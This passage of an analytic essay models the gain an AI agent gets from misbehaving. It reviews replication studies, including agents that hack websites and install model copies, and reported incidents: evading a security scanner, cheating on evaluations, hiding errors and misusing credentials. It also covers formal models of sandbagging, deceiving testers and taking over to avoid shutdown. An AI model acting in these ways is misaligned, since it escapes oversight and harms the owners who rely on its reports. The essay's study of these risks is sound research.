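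The population then becomes good at whatever earns resources, which may include deceiving the people who allocate them. Suppose evaluators give one system 8 points for useful work. A second system does equally useful work but also misleads them into awarding 2 extra points. If systems with more points get more computing power, the second system's lineage grows faster. Harris proves that selection favors both capability and deception when each adds to fitness in this way. He suggests basing the allocation on objective tests instead of human judgment. That would remove the reward for misleading evaluators, but systems could still gain by exploiting a badly designed test, as the boat-racing system did.

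Boudry and Friederich accept that the danger would be grave if AI systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. In a 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction between a breeder scenario, in which people control which systems reproduce, and an ecosystem scenario, in which variants compete and copy themselves without oversight. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry welcomes the paper as agreeing with him and Friederich that the question is who controls reproduction.

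So the dispute with Hendrycks is mostly about which conditions will hold. In an ecosystem, the copying-cost condition applies directly, and a modeler has good reason to include resources in a machine's payoff function once selection has had time to work. If people breed the machines, the payoff function should contain whatever the breeders reward, including traits they reward by mistake. A machine that takes resources would then spread only if the breeders didn't notice or profited from it.

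A program can pass from breeding to an ecosystem without escaping from anyone. The newsletter's author approved every copy in advance by writing the line of code that buys new servers, and has made no choices about the copies since. The same would happen with the shops if the developer stopped filling orders himself and let the program open a new branch whenever its account held enough money. He could still switch off every copy, but until he did, the number of copies would depend on the money in the account.

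## Do existing AI systems earn, spend and copy as the models assume?

A program that opens a new branch whenever its account holds enough money has to earn more than it costs to run and set up each branch without help. An economist who explains its behavior by a need for resources should also expect it to seek them when they are scarce. Researchers have tested these assumptions on existing systems, mostly separately. The systems have improved much faster at copying themselves than at earning money, and the evidence on whether they seek resources is mixed.

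### Earning enough to keep running

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define the kind of machine that the resource argument describes. A self-sovereign agent works without real-time human oversight. It obtains and manages enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed sponsor. It can move or copy itself, so that no single party can easily shut it down, and it can change its strategies or tools when conditions change. The requirement about money comes down to a break-even condition:

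E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The left side is the agent's expected revenue over a period such as a week. The right side is its total spending on running the language model, outside tools, rented servers, payment fees and failed attempts. In the shop, the program had a surplus because the owner gave it more compute than its work required. A self-sovereign agent has to find customers instead. A hosting company can still close the agent's account however much money it has, so Qu and colleagues also require the agent to start new copies faster than people take them down.

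As an example of earning, Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. This is revenue, so it covers only the left side of the condition. They mention that some systems run for about a dollar an hour, or $168 for a week of continuous running. At that price, the agent would have had about $32 left for all other costs, and only for as long as readers kept coming. They also cite a test in which leading agents completed 2.5 per cent of freelance projects, but it dates from 2025 and is no guide to current models.

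A better-documented attempt had much worse results. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on the live internet for about twelve weeks in the spring of 2026, using models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Every call to the model reduced an agent's budget, and an agent whose budget ran out would stop. The agents began with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going before it ran out. From 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. The first money any agent earned on its own came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's allowance, for a book of essays that one agent had compiled and put on sale.

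One agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep, because an early setting woke it every five minutes through the night at a few cents each time. The agents also faced obstacles to earning money. Websites asked for phone numbers and set puzzles meant to keep machines out, and platforms blocked the agents' attempts to charge for their work. People had to create the agents' accounts. Masumori and colleagues also blame the agents' own abilities, writing that a model that competently solves an assigned problem is much weaker at finding the problems whose solution would keep it running.

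The instrumental argument assumes a planner that can see how resources would serve its goal and work out how to get them. The OpenLife agents had every encouragement to think about money but didn't find a way to make it. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better, though they would face the same identity checks.

Agents can spend money more easily than they can earn it. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tests 12 model configurations that spend from a wallet to buy information for a client, in 1,872 scored runs. The payment system x402 lets a client's agent buy data piece by piece, and correcting a wrong answer afterwards doesn't recover the money. An agent may pay twice for the same filing and still value the company correctly. The client then loses money without the agent gaining any, so a modeler can't infer the agent's gain g from the principal's loss.

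If agents begin to fund themselves, their developers may still collect part of what they earn. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that copies itself: each copy keeps its own wallet, all copies share a wallet with the developer, or each copy pays the developer a share of its surplus above some threshold. They expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers have a reason to build them. An economist modeling such an agent would need both justifications, one for the money it spends on itself and another for the money it passes on.

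### Servers that rent more servers

The newsletter program that buys its own servers now has a close relative. In September 2026 Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, described a network of servers that share freely licensed videos and hold Bitcoin. Every twelve hours, each server checks its finances. If it has enough, it rents another server, installs the same software there and passes on 40 per cent of the Bitcoin it has left after paying the costs. It makes a copy only if it would still have enough for

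60 × (1 + c) days of rent

where c is a number called caution. The first server has a c of 0.5 and so keeps at least 90 days in reserve. Each new server inherits its parent's caution with a small random change.

Dogariu and Pouwelse ran real software in a simulated environment with no paying customers. They used a private test version of the Bitcoin network, an imitation of a hosting company's ordering system, and separate compartments on a single workstation in place of rented machines. A simulated day took about 22 seconds.

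In the first run, the original server received €10,000 and no further income. Each server cost €98 for 30 days, so the money could cover a little over 3,000 server-days. The network grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, then ran out of money, and the last server expired on day 153. In the second run, a script paid the servers ten times their rent because the test network lost about half of the payments. Over 510 simulated days, the network recorded 268 births and 190 deaths. The number of live servers stayed between roughly 40 and 80, largely because the script stopped paying when there were 60 and resumed when there were 40.

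These runs show that a program following fixed rules can turn money into copies of itself, but not where the money would come from. Storage on the network cost €241 per terabyte per month, about ten times the commercial rate, so customers would have to want something that ordinary hosts refuse to carry. The creator also kept control over the program, because each server checks the project's repository every minute and installs any new software it finds there. A server that is about to shut down and can't find another one sends its remaining funds to the operator's wallet.

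Inherited differences in caution also provide a small test of selection. While income was flowing, servers with low caution made copies about 50 per cent faster than those with high caution, and they were slightly less likely to die when it stopped. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favored low caution, and they suggest that the pauses in income were too short for large reserves to be worth keeping. Yet by day 450 the most cautious group made up about 43 per cent of the live servers and the least cautious about 40 per cent, and both had grown at the expense of the middle. A single run in which both extremes grew is weak evidence about the direction of selection.

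### Language models that copy software

*RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks from 2025, tests the abilities a language model would need to copy itself: obtaining resources, extracting its weights (the numbers that training produces), installing them on another machine and staying there. The five models tested were no credible threat at the time, but they succeeded at many of the parts. They could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. In its description of the tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cautions that a model able to complete every part might still fail at the whole.

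Other results from 2025 also cover parts of self-replication or simplified versions of it. In *SOCK* (2025), eight models attempted five replication tasks each in a controlled environment and completed 26 of the 40. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks a simplified form of self-replication alongside more general skills. It reports that the best models have a success rate above 40 per cent on software tasks that take a person an hour, up from less than 5 per cent in late 2023.

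In May 2026 the research group Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which tested the whole sequence. An agent had to find a weakness in a website, steal login details and install a working language model on the machine behind it, along with a copy of the agent's own instructions and supporting software. The table gives the success rates, including an earlier result that The Decoder reports for comparison.

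| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen | about 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own weights | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own weights | 6–19% |

The rise from 5 to 81 per cent took about a year. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much weaker results on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

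Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights private, so agents running on Claude or GPT installed Qwen, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Selection requires copies to resemble the original, but these did so only partly, because they received its instructions without the model that had carried them out so well. Suppose the installed Qwen model succeeds in a third of its attempts, the best rate for a Qwen model in the table. Each copy would then have to attack more than three machines, on average, before somebody removed it, or the number of copies would fall.

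Unlike a program on a rented server, a copy on a hijacked machine pays no rent and needs no identity document, so it can keep running even if it fails the break-even condition. In the copying-cost model of the shops, c would be close to zero, where theft spreads most easily. But the copy can't run on just any machine. The smaller Qwen model in the test ran on an A100, a data-center processor that an ordinary web server lacks. The machine's owner also has good reason to remove the copy.

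All of this evidence concerns ability. Palisade's prompt told the agents to replicate, so the experiment does not test whether a model would do so unasked. In *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, several experts told Live Science that they worry more about criminals who use agents to automate familiar attacks. A modeler could explain a criminal's agent by the criminal's payoff, without a theory of what the machine gains.

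In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", because the only two replication studies they assessed had opposing results. Their review covers models available up to mid-2025, before most of the rise in Palisade's figures, so the rating is already out of date. Their more lasting observation is that a convincing test may be impossible to run responsibly, since the realistic way to find out whether an agent can survive on the open internet is to release one there.

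### What agents do when resources run short

The most direct test of resource-seeking is *AI Agent Economics* (2026), by Zhang and Shang. They placed six identical agents in each of 24 simulated worlds, using GPT models in half the worlds and DeepSeek models in the rest. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and lost 3 a day, plus 0.08 for every call to its model. An agent that reached zero was eliminated. New energy came only from three computer-security puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could talk, vote, run for office and give each other energy, and they had no instructions on how to deal with one another.

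Six agents that solved every puzzle would have earned 70 units a day, well above their fixed charges of 18. In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, the agents solved 62 puzzles in total and earned 944 units. Their running costs at the stated prices were about 3,840 units, so their earnings covered about a quarter of these costs and they relied mostly on their starting balances.

The agents made 86 energy transfers to one another in those 12 worlds, although an agent whose payoff was simply its own energy should have kept what it had. The transfers averaged only about 1.6 units, but 32 of them gave an agent enough to cover the next day's charge when it otherwise could not have. The agents repaid 18 loans, which would account for about 36 of the transfers, counting both the loans and the repayments. The rest look more like help, or like energy given in return for something the records don't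 capture.

In half of these worlds, the winner of an election decided who got which puzzle. In the other half, the winner had only a title, and a lottery assigned the work. Winners who assigned the work gave themselves a larger share than the lottery gave winners who had only the title, and energy became more unequal. This is the nearest thing in the experiment to an agent taking resources at others' expense. But these winners also left fewer days with no work assigned, and no agent was shut out for as long as some were under the lottery.

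Zhang and Shang then changed one feature at a time, testing each change in four worlds. Deleting the sentence that told agents to survive made little difference. All the agents still ran out of energy, and rescues rose by 0.5 per world. So that sentence was not producing the behavior, although the agents could still see their balances and what happened when a balance reached zero.

Making energy symbolic had a much larger effect. Balances were still displayed and agents could still transfer energy, but running out no longer had any consequence. Transfers fell from 41 in the matching worlds to 1, and rescues from 12 to none, even though every agent now survived all 25 days and had more time to make transfers. This fits the instrumental account, in which energy matters for what it makes possible. However, the result depends on very few worlds, as nearly all of the fall occurred in the two that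 used GPT. The DeepSeek agents had transferred hardly any energy even when running out had consequences.

The agents kept competing for puzzles after energy had lost its use. In the four symbolic worlds they contested 89 elections and made 36 promises of access to work, and the increase in promises came entirely from DeepSeek. If their payoff counted only compute, we would expect them to be indifferent to the puzzles. They may have treated solving puzzles as their task, or a visible balance as a score. They may also have been reproducing how people behave in elections. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but under each of them the payoff function includes something other than survival.

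The agents also had opportunities to cheat, but the records contain few cases of it. Across all 24 worlds, they made 54 promises of access to work, of which they kept 15 and clearly broke 2. In most of the other cases, the agent never had the chance to keep or break its promise, for instance because it lost the election.

The first experiments of this kind were much simpler. In December 2022, Johnson and Obradovich offered four early OpenAI models payment in tokens, which meant a promise to buy more of the model's services (*Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, 2023). The most capable model, text-davinci-003, chose the largest payment in 92 per cent of decisions that affected nobody else, whether the best answer was the highest number on offer or zero. When it could share, it gave away a median of about 30 per cent. The money for the tokens went to OpenAI, and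 the model had no account in which to keep them. Its answers show that it could follow a stated payoff, but they don't show that it needed one.

The OpenLife agents had a limited supply of real money. Masumori and colleagues built them on a platform that comes with the standing instruction "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April, the researchers deleted this instruction and told the agents they were artificial life. The agents then started far more conversations on their own, though other changes at about the same time make the cause uncertain. As their money ran down, the agents waited, saved and changed what they published. The researchers saw no attempt to seize resources or escape supervision.

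They contrast this with an earlier simulation by Masumori and Ikegami, in which language models short of food sometimes attacked their competitors and neglected their assigned task. That simulation offered attack as a move, whereas on the real internet an agent would have had to find a way to attack, and the researchers watching could have stopped it at any time. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the studies and doesn't estimate how likely self-preservation is.

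The deleted instruction also makes it harder to draw conclusions from ordinary commercial agents. If a platform tells its agents not to acquire resources and they don't, their restraint may come from the instruction and could disappear if it were removed. An economist writing down such an agent's payoff function would have to specify the prompt as well as the model.

### What published incidents reveal about motive

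Simulations can differ from the situations in which agents do harm. In 2026, OpenAI began publishing accounts of its own agents' misbehaviour, and these allow a rough comparison of what the agents stood to gain.

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model built for long tasks that had taken unwanted actions during limited use inside the company. In one case, it worked around a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable on its own. The model's apparent gain was progress on its assignment. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring access for some users.

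In a case that Fortune (2026) covered in September, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki and used it to exchange tips on cheating at evaluation tasks. The gain was a better score, as it seems to have been when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A mistaken belief about scoring circulated among those agents, so part of what they were after may not have existed. A modeler therefore has to define g as what the agent expects to gain, because an observer who looked only at what it obtained might conclude that it had no motive.

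OpenAI disclosed six more cases later that month. They included hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. Hiding an error protects a score or an appearance of success. Login credentials are a resource in the broad sense because they allow further actions, but an agent may want them only to finish its current task. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that in another of the six cases, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". This case is harder to classify because release from an instruction is neither money nor compute, though it could help an agent get either, or finish a task that the instruction obstructed.

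The published cases suggest that AI systems act more to complete tasks than to accumulate resources. This is evidence against a payoff function that rewards a machine for its bank balance, but it doesn't refute the argument that machines seek resources because resources help with tasks.

A single incident can rarely show whether a program values resources for themselves or only as a means to its task. Suppose the shop's program uses the owner's password to rent a faster server and then answers all the waiting emails. It might do this whether its payoff counts replies or servers, and the difference would show only after the last email had gone out. An experimenter can run the situation again with no emails waiting, or with a server that is already fast enough, but an incident happens once, and the investigators usually stop the agent before anyone learns what it would have done next.

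A model's written reasoning gives some evidence of why it acted. In the scanner case, OpenAI found that the model had written, both to the user and in its private reasoning, that it was acting to get around the scanner. That rules out an accident and establishes the immediate purpose, but it doesn't establish why the model pursued that purpose. The reason might have been the user's request, a habit that training had rewarded or something else. The written reasoning may also omit whatever actually determined the choice.

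*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to deceive. An agent that hides what it has done is behaving as if detection would leave it worse off, which is what the term p in the deterrence condition requires. The deception looks much the same whether the consequence is a lower score, an interruption or the loss of access. METR warns that public accounts often contain too little detail to interpret.

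The published cases are also only a selection of those that occurred. OpenAI said, in a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. In October it disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data, and classed two of them as critical. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company did not discover or disclose them until months after they occurred. Agents that successfully hid their actions are missing from the record.

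The setting also biases the record. The six September cases involved unreleased models in training and evaluation, where agents are scored but seldom have access to money. Such a record would contain many agents pursuing scores even if the same models would have stolen money given the chance.

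## How is the gain from misbehaviour written into a model?

In the deterrence condition, g ≤ pδV, the gain from misbehaviour, g, depends on what the AI agent is assumed to pursue, such as a score or money. Published models write this gain in five main ways: as a fixed sum, a preference for a different action, a score that counts alongside the owner's profit, the reverse of whatever the principal wants, or the value of escaping shutdown. The choice affects how far the machine goes wrong, in which direction, and which safeguards help.

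### A fixed sum

The shop examples use the simplest form, in which misbehaviour is all or nothing. The threat of dismissal deters misbehaviour that gains the program up to 18, so the program turns down a gain of 17 and takes one of 19, and it misbehaves in the same way whether the gain is 19 or 1,900.

A gain of this kind counts only if the agent believes the situation is real. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models this with a principal who can test an AI agent before deciding whether to deploy it. Once deployed, a misaligned agent receives R for the bad action and −1 for the good one. It receives 0 if it is never deployed. The bad action brings it nothing in a test. The principal makes every test look like the real task and erases the agent's memory in between, so the agent can't tell them apart and has to take the good action with the same probability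 x every time.

Suppose the principal deploys only agents that pass all N tests. The misaligned agent then expects

xᴺ[(1 − x)R − x]

and does best with

x = [N/(N + 1)] × [R/(R + 1)]

If R is 3, a misaligned agent takes the good action 37.5 per cent of the time with one test and 67.5 per cent of the time with nine. It has only about a 3 per cent chance of passing all nine. Testing therefore exposes most misaligned agents and also improves the behavior of those that get through.

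A larger gain improves behavior in this model, whereas it makes theft more likely under the deterrence condition. The agent can obtain R only if it is deployed, so R is also its reason to accept deployment. It will accept only if the required probability of good behavior is at most R/(R + 1), which is 75 per cent when R is 3 and 90 per cent when R is 9. This result depends on the agent's payoff of −1 for honest work, which is worse than its payoff for no work. Chen and colleagues show that the principal could obtain good behavior every time if the agent preferred honest work to no work, as the shop's program does with its surplus of 4.

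The same discount applies in the shop. Suppose the program thinks there is a chance t that the untraceable 40 is a test, in which it would gain nothing and certainly lose its place. Compared with honesty, stealing is worth

(1 − t)(40 − 18) − 36t

This is negative once t exceeds about 38 per cent, so the owner could deter the theft by making tests common and realistic, without raising pay or watching the till more closely.

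However, the program must be unable to recognize a test. Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that leading models distinguish test transcripts from real ones well above chance. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests can still expose misaligned agents that receive imperfect clues, provided the principal commits to the procedure in advance. If the agent always knows when it is being tested, the tests are useless. The discount also assumes that the agent's payoff depends on something in the outside world. An agent whose payoff is a high score can get one in a test too, so suspecting a test doesn't reduce its gain.

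### A different target

An agent may also do roughly what the principal wants but consistently too much or too little of it. Bergemann and colleagues represent this with a bias b. Let a be the agent's action and θ the best action for the principal, which only the agent knows. Their payoffs are

principal: −(a − θ)²

agent: −(a − θ − b)²

Suppose the shop's program orders milk. Tomorrow's demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 crates, and the program can predict it exactly. Demand in hundreds of crates, θ, then lies between 0 and 1. If b is 0.25, the program orders 25 crates too many every day, and the owner's loss is b² = 0.0625. Without the program, she would order 50 crates every day and lose 1/12, or about 0.083, on average, so she is better off with the program despite its bias.

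She can do better by setting a limit on orders. The best limit in this model is 1 − b, or 75 crates, and it reduces her average loss to

b² − (4/3)b³ ≈ 0.042

The limit applies whenever demand exceeds 50 crates. On those days demand averages 75, so the program orders too many about as often as too few. Without a limit, the owner would be better off dropping the program once its bias exceeded 29 crates. With the best limit, the program remains useful up to a bias of 50 crates.

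Here the gain from misbehaviour depends on how much the program over-orders. If it orders x more than the owner wants, it gains 2bx − x² and she loses x². The program gains 0.0049 from the first extra crate, and the owner loses 0.0001. A modeler who uses this form should therefore expect frequent, small misbehaviour, which the owner may not find worth punishing. The fixed-sum form predicts no misbehaviour below a threshold and complete theft above it.

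The quadratic form also makes the bias easy to cancel. If the designer subtracts 2ba from the program's reward, a penalty of 0.5 per hundred crates, the program will order exactly what the owner needs. The penalty is only a number in the reward function, so it costs no money. But the designer has to know b. If the designer estimated it at 0.15, the program would still order 10 crates too many.

When the owner doesn't know the bias, she has to set one limit for every possible bias. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be zero or 50 crates. Under Bergemann and colleagues' formula, the limit is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, which is about 0.65, or 65 crates. Her average loss is then about 0.054, compared with 0.125 if she sets no limit.

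Testing a program's ability may not help the owner choose a limit. Suppose a weak program can handle orders of up to 80 crates and has a bias of 10, while a strong one can handle 100 and has a bias of 40. The owner would like to let the weak program order up to 80 crates and limit the strong one to 60. The strong program can then fail the test on purpose to get the looser limit, a tactic that AI researchers call sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues prove that if bias always rises with ability, the owner does no better by evaluating programs than by giving them all the same limit. If stronger programs are less biased, they have no reason to hide their ability, and the owner does as well as if she knew each program's type.

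### A score added to profit

An agent may also want something that is of no use to its owner and still care about the owner's business. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, the economist Gabor Pinter gives each firm's agent a computing capacity A, of which it diverts an amount d to an unauthorized task. The agent maximizes

m(X)Π(A − d) + ψ log(1 + d/d₀)

Π is the firm's profit from the capacity left for useful work. The second term is the proxy score, such as a grade for passing tests without solving the underlying problem. A higher ψ gives the score more weight, and d₀ sets how quickly the returns to diversion diminish. X is the average diversion across all firms, and m(X) is the share of profit that firms expect to keep. This share is less than one because diversion raises the chance of a common loss, such as a failure of systems that many firms share.

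An agent that diverts some of its capacity, but not all, chooses d so that

m(X)Π′(A − d) = ψ/(d₀ + d)

The left side is the expected profit lost by diverting a little more, and the right side is the resulting increase in the score. The condition includes no penalty, so the agent holds back only because it also values profit. It may divert nothing despite having the wrong objective. In Pinter's main example, the first bit of diversion reduces profit at a rate of 0.20. With d₀ = 0.1 and ψ = 0.018, it would raise the score at a rate of only 0.18, so an agent that expects no diversion elsewhere diverts nothing.

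Market prices strengthen this restraint, an effect Pinter calls price discipline. Suppose all the agents in the example divert half of their capacity. Useful computing becomes scarce, and at the old wage the return to a little more of it would rise from 0.20 to about 0.32. Firms with less useful computing also want fewer workers, so wages fall by about 13 per cent. Cheaper labor raises the return further, to about 0.35, and makes diversion less attractive.

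The shared risk encourages diversion because the expected loss reduces the value of honest work but not the score. In the example, a common loss destroys 99 per cent of output, and its probability is 92 per cent if every agent diverts half of its capacity. Firms then expect to keep only about 9 per cent of their profit, so the return of 0.35 from honest work is worth about 0.03 to an agent. With ψ = 0.023, further diversion raises the score at a rate of 0.038, which is more than 0.03, so the agent prefers to divert more.

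As a result, the same economy can settle at very different levels of diversion. If agents expect others to divert about 3 per cent, firms expect to keep 86 per cent of their profit, and each agent chooses to divert about 3 per cent. If agents expect 87 per cent, firms expect to keep only about 2 per cent, so useful work is hardly worth doing and each agent chooses 87 per cent. A third equilibrium, at 35 per cent, is unstable because a small error in expectations leads to choices even further from it.

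The two stable outcomes depend on how Pinter writes the gain. If a common loss reduced the score in the same proportion as profit, m(X) would multiply both terms and drop out of the agent's choice. The high-diversion outcome would then disappear, although diversion would still put other firms at risk. Multiple equilibria also require a severe loss and a sufficiently high probability, and Pinter chose the example's figures to show that such equilibria are possible.

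To find more plausible figures, Pinter asked four language models to assess a hypothetical economy of 10,000 software firms over one year. Each gave three sets of estimates of how much capacity agents would divert if there were no shared risk, how likely a common loss would be if agents diverted 10 per cent, and how much income people would keep after such a loss. He put the central estimates into the model. In all 12 cases it had a single equilibrium, with diversion between 1.01 and 6.63 per cent and a probability of a common loss between 0.10 and 1.33 per cent.

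The low diversion is mostly an assumption of the exercise, because the language models supplied it. The model itself adds the effect of shared risk, which raised diversion by no more than 0.13 percentage points. The exercise therefore suggests the feedback is weak at these values, but it doesn't measure how much real agents divert. The language models also disagreed about what counts as diversion, and some of their scenarios were much worse, with probabilities of a common loss of 68 and 83 per cent. Pinter could also produce three equilibria by combining values from within one response's ranges, though no language model had proposed that combination.

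Because the agent values profit, changes in technology can alter its behavior even if its objective stays the same. In another example, AI takes over more tasks, and the share that still needs human labor falls from 65 to 55 per cent. Wages fall by 11 per cent, but diversion falls too, from 11.4 to 6.6 per cent of capacity, because useful computing has become more productive. This assumes that firms don't respond by installing more capacity. A model with a fixed g would not capture this effect, because g doesn't depend on the value of the agent's honest work.

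### The reverse of what the principal wants

A designer who knows nothing about an AI system's goals can ask what is the most harm it could do. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) suppose that the system is either aligned, and maximizes the designer's payoff, or misaligned, and minimizes it. If the designer's payoff is u, the misaligned system's payoff is −u, so it gains whatever the designer loses.

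In one example, a risky treatment would help 40 per cent of patients and harm the rest. The designer gets 1 for treating a patient who benefits, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated. With no further information, the designer's best choice is to treat nobody. The designer can show the AI an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and ask how it relates to the need for treatment.

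In the best case, everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does. If the AI reports this, the designer treats the right patients and gets 0.4. A misaligned AI would report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, which matches what the designer already knows, so the designer cannot detect the lie. The designer then treats the whole of the larger group, none of whom benefit, and gets −0.6.

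Showing the AI a rarer attribute limits the damage. To get a group treated, the AI has to claim that at least half of its members need treatment. If the attribute picks out slightly less than 20 per cent of patients, the AI can't make that claim about the other patients, because half of them would be more than 40 per cent of all patients. It can then influence only the small group's treatment. The table gives the results.

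| What the AI sees | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| An attribute of just under 20% of patients | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| An attribute of 40% of patients | −0.6 | 0.4 |

The straight lines joining these three points form the efficient frontier, where no other choice of attribute improves one case without worsening the other. Between the first two points, raising the best case by 0.1 lowers the worst case by 0.1, and between the second and third it lowers the worst case by 0.2. A designer who gives the worst case less than a third of the weight should show the AI the 40 per cent attribute. If the weight is between a third and a half, the rarer attribute is better, and above a half the designer should show the AI nothing. The weight on the worst case is not quite the chance that the AI is misaligned, because the worst case also assumes that the attribute predicts need in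 the way most useful to a liar.

A revised version of *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) lets the designer fix how many patients the AI treats. If the AI must choose exactly 40 per cent of them, the worst payoff improves from −0.6 to −0.4, while the best stays at 0.4. The designer can also restrict how informative the AI's data may be. Suppose 4/9 of patients would benefit from treatment, and the designer puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. With unrestricted data, the designer does best not to use the AI. If the designer instead chooses data in which at least a third of any group the AI can pick out would benefit, and lets it treat a sixth of all patients, the best payoff is 1/6 and the worst is −1/18, because even a hostile AI's choice includes some patients who would benefit. The weighted payoff is 1/36, so the AI is worth using.

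Both versions limit how much harm the AI can do but don't explain why it would do any. Fudenberg and Liang say that a misaligned AI need not be malicious, since its effective objective only has to differ from the designer's. In this model, though, an AI with a milder conflict of interest would often do less damage than the worst case. The worst case is useful to a designer who wants a guarantee, but too pessimistic as a prediction of what most misaligned systems would do.

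### The value of escaping shutdown

The agent may also gain by making sure that nobody can switch it off. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a very capable AI that receives r in every period in which it runs. While it obeys people, there is a chance h per period that they shut it down for good. It can instead take over at a one-time cost C, after which nobody can stop it. It earns nothing in the period of the takeover. With a discount factor δ, its gain from taking over is

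δr/(1 − δ) − r/[1 − δ(1 − h)] − C

The first term is the value of running forever from the next period on, and the second is the value of obeying until a shutdown comes. The machine gains from taking over if C is less than the first term minus the second.

With δ = 0.99 and h = 0.01, running freely is worth 99r and obeying is worth 50.25r, so the AI would pay up to 48.75 periods' reward to take over. With δ = 0.9 and h = 0.1, it would pay only 3.74. If taking over costs nothing, it pays when

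δ > 1/(1 + √h)

At a shutdown risk of 1 per cent per period, the threshold is about 0.91. At a shutdown risk of 50 per cent, an AI with δ = 0.5 would not take over even if it lost only the current period's payoff by doing so, because it gives too little weight to later periods.

In the deterrence condition, a higher risk of shutdown discourages misbehaviour because the AI is shut down if it is caught. Here, by contrast, h is the chance that the AI is shut down despite good behaviour, so a higher h makes rebellion more attractive. If people never switched off an obedient AI, h would be zero and the AI would have nothing to gain by taking over.

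Saklakov also argues that if the gain is zero or more, peace can't last. People who understand the AI's incentives will try to shut it down first, and the AI will expect this and fight. If the gain is negative, both sides can leave each other alone. He represents an aligned AI by making C so large that the AI never gains from taking over.

The thresholds apply when a takeover is certain to succeed. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability z and that failure means immediate shutdown. With δ = 0.99, h = 0.01 and no other cost, the AI attempts a takeover only if 99z exceeds 50.25, which requires a chance of success of about 51 per cent. In the less patient case, it needs about 58 per cent. Few existing systems could expect such odds against the people who run their servers, so the model is mainly relevant to much more powerful machines.

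### Which forms fit which justification?

A fixed sum represents a developer's income well, because 40 is worth 40 to the developer whatever else happens that day. For a machine that needs resources, a fixed sum works only while the machine can use more of them. If a program has only 20 emails left to answer, a fixed gain of 40 would overstate its incentive to misbehave.

The bias form can also represent a creator's income. Suppose the developer wants the shop to have the right amount of milk, but a dairy also pays him a commission of 2b for every hundred crates. His payoff is

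−(a − θ)² + 2ba

This equals −(a − θ − b)² plus terms that don't depend on the order, so a program that acts for him will order exactly b too much. A modeler could therefore estimate the bias from the developer's contracts, without studying the program. A fixed bias is a less natural way to model the pursuit of resources. A program that requests compute for a task might ask for b more than it needs, but if it could always use more, it would have no preferred amount.

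Pinter's proxy score fits neither justification, because it brings in neither income nor compute. It is closest to the literal reading, in which the payoff is the training reward, and it fits the published incidents in which agents cheated for better scores. A need for resources could instead enter the model through the profit term. Pinter suggests that an agent might value the firm's profit because revenue pays for its compute, in which case its need for resources would give it a reason to do honest work.

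Pure opposition describes almost any creator poorly. A thief, for example, wants the money and doesn't care about the owner's other losses. Suppose a company earns a fee for every treatment its AI recommends, and the larger group of 60 per cent contains all the patients who need treatment. The company's AI will recommend treating that group, which happens to be the right advice and gives the designer 0.2. A hostile AI will recommend treating the smaller group, where nobody benefits, and the designer gets −0.4. Fixing the number of treatments removes the company's temptation, but a hostile AI can still choose the wrong patients. The opposition form would suit a creator who profits from the owner's failure, such as a rival firm.

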